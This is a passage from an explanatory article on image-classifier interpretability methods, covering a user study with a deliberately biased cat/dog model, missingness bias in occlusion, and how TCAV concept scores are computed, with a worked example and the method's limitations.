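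They also trained a deliberately biased model on 50 dark cats and 50 beige dogs. They showed 24 people pairs of visualisations, one from this model and one from a normal model, and asked which model seemed to highlight only the parts that matter for telling cats from dogs. People chose the normal model in 149 of 192 comparisons, or about 78%. This is well above chance, but participants didn't have to work out that the biased model relied on colour. Training on just 100 images may also have made that model worse in ways that were easy to see.

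The method can introduce two kinds of missingness bias. Covering a patch with zeros creates an unusual image, and switching off most of the feature maps creates an unusual pattern inside the network. The later layers normally receive all the features together, so their response to one group alone may differ from what that group contributes to an ordinary prediction.

### Starting from a concept instead of a map

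Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), avoids matching regions. The user chooses a concept, such as stripes, and collects images that show it, along with random images that mostly don't. As Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues describe it, a linear classifier then learns to separate the network's internal activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector, $v$, is the direction from the random images' activations towards those of the striped images.

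The next step is to measure whether moving an image's activations slightly in that direction would raise the class score. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations and $g$ is the rest of the network, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla g\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v$$

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. In a layer with two features, suppose the vector for stripes is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient of the "zebra" score for one photograph is (1.0, −0.5). The sensitivity is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so stripes raise the score for this photograph. If the result is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Since even a meaningless direction can produce a high score, Kim and colleagues compare it with the scores from random sets of images.

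TCAV already includes the sample and the statistic as part of the method. It needs no patch or fill, and it takes only about one forward and one backward pass per image, not counting the examples used to learn the concept. It can also test a property that covers the whole picture, such as blur or a colour cast, which no occlusion patch could isolate.

Unlike an occlusion map, a TCAV score doesn't show location, so a high score for "text" could come from a hospital tag in the corner or the lettering on a car. The score also doesn't reflect the size of the effect, because a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 5. TCAV uses gradients, so it predicts only the effect of small changes and can't be run on a model whose internals the user can't access.

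If most of the striped images show fabric, the vector may represent fabric as much as stripes. A different collection of images could give a different score for the same model, much as a different fill can change an occlusion map.

TCAV's biggest drawback is that the user has to think of the concept first. Nobody would have tested blue padding strips before SpRAy revealed them. ACE, which Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also describe, is meant to solve this by cutting images into segments, clustering the segments by their activations and running TCAV on each cluster. It can still miss a concept that doesn't appear in the images the user supplied.
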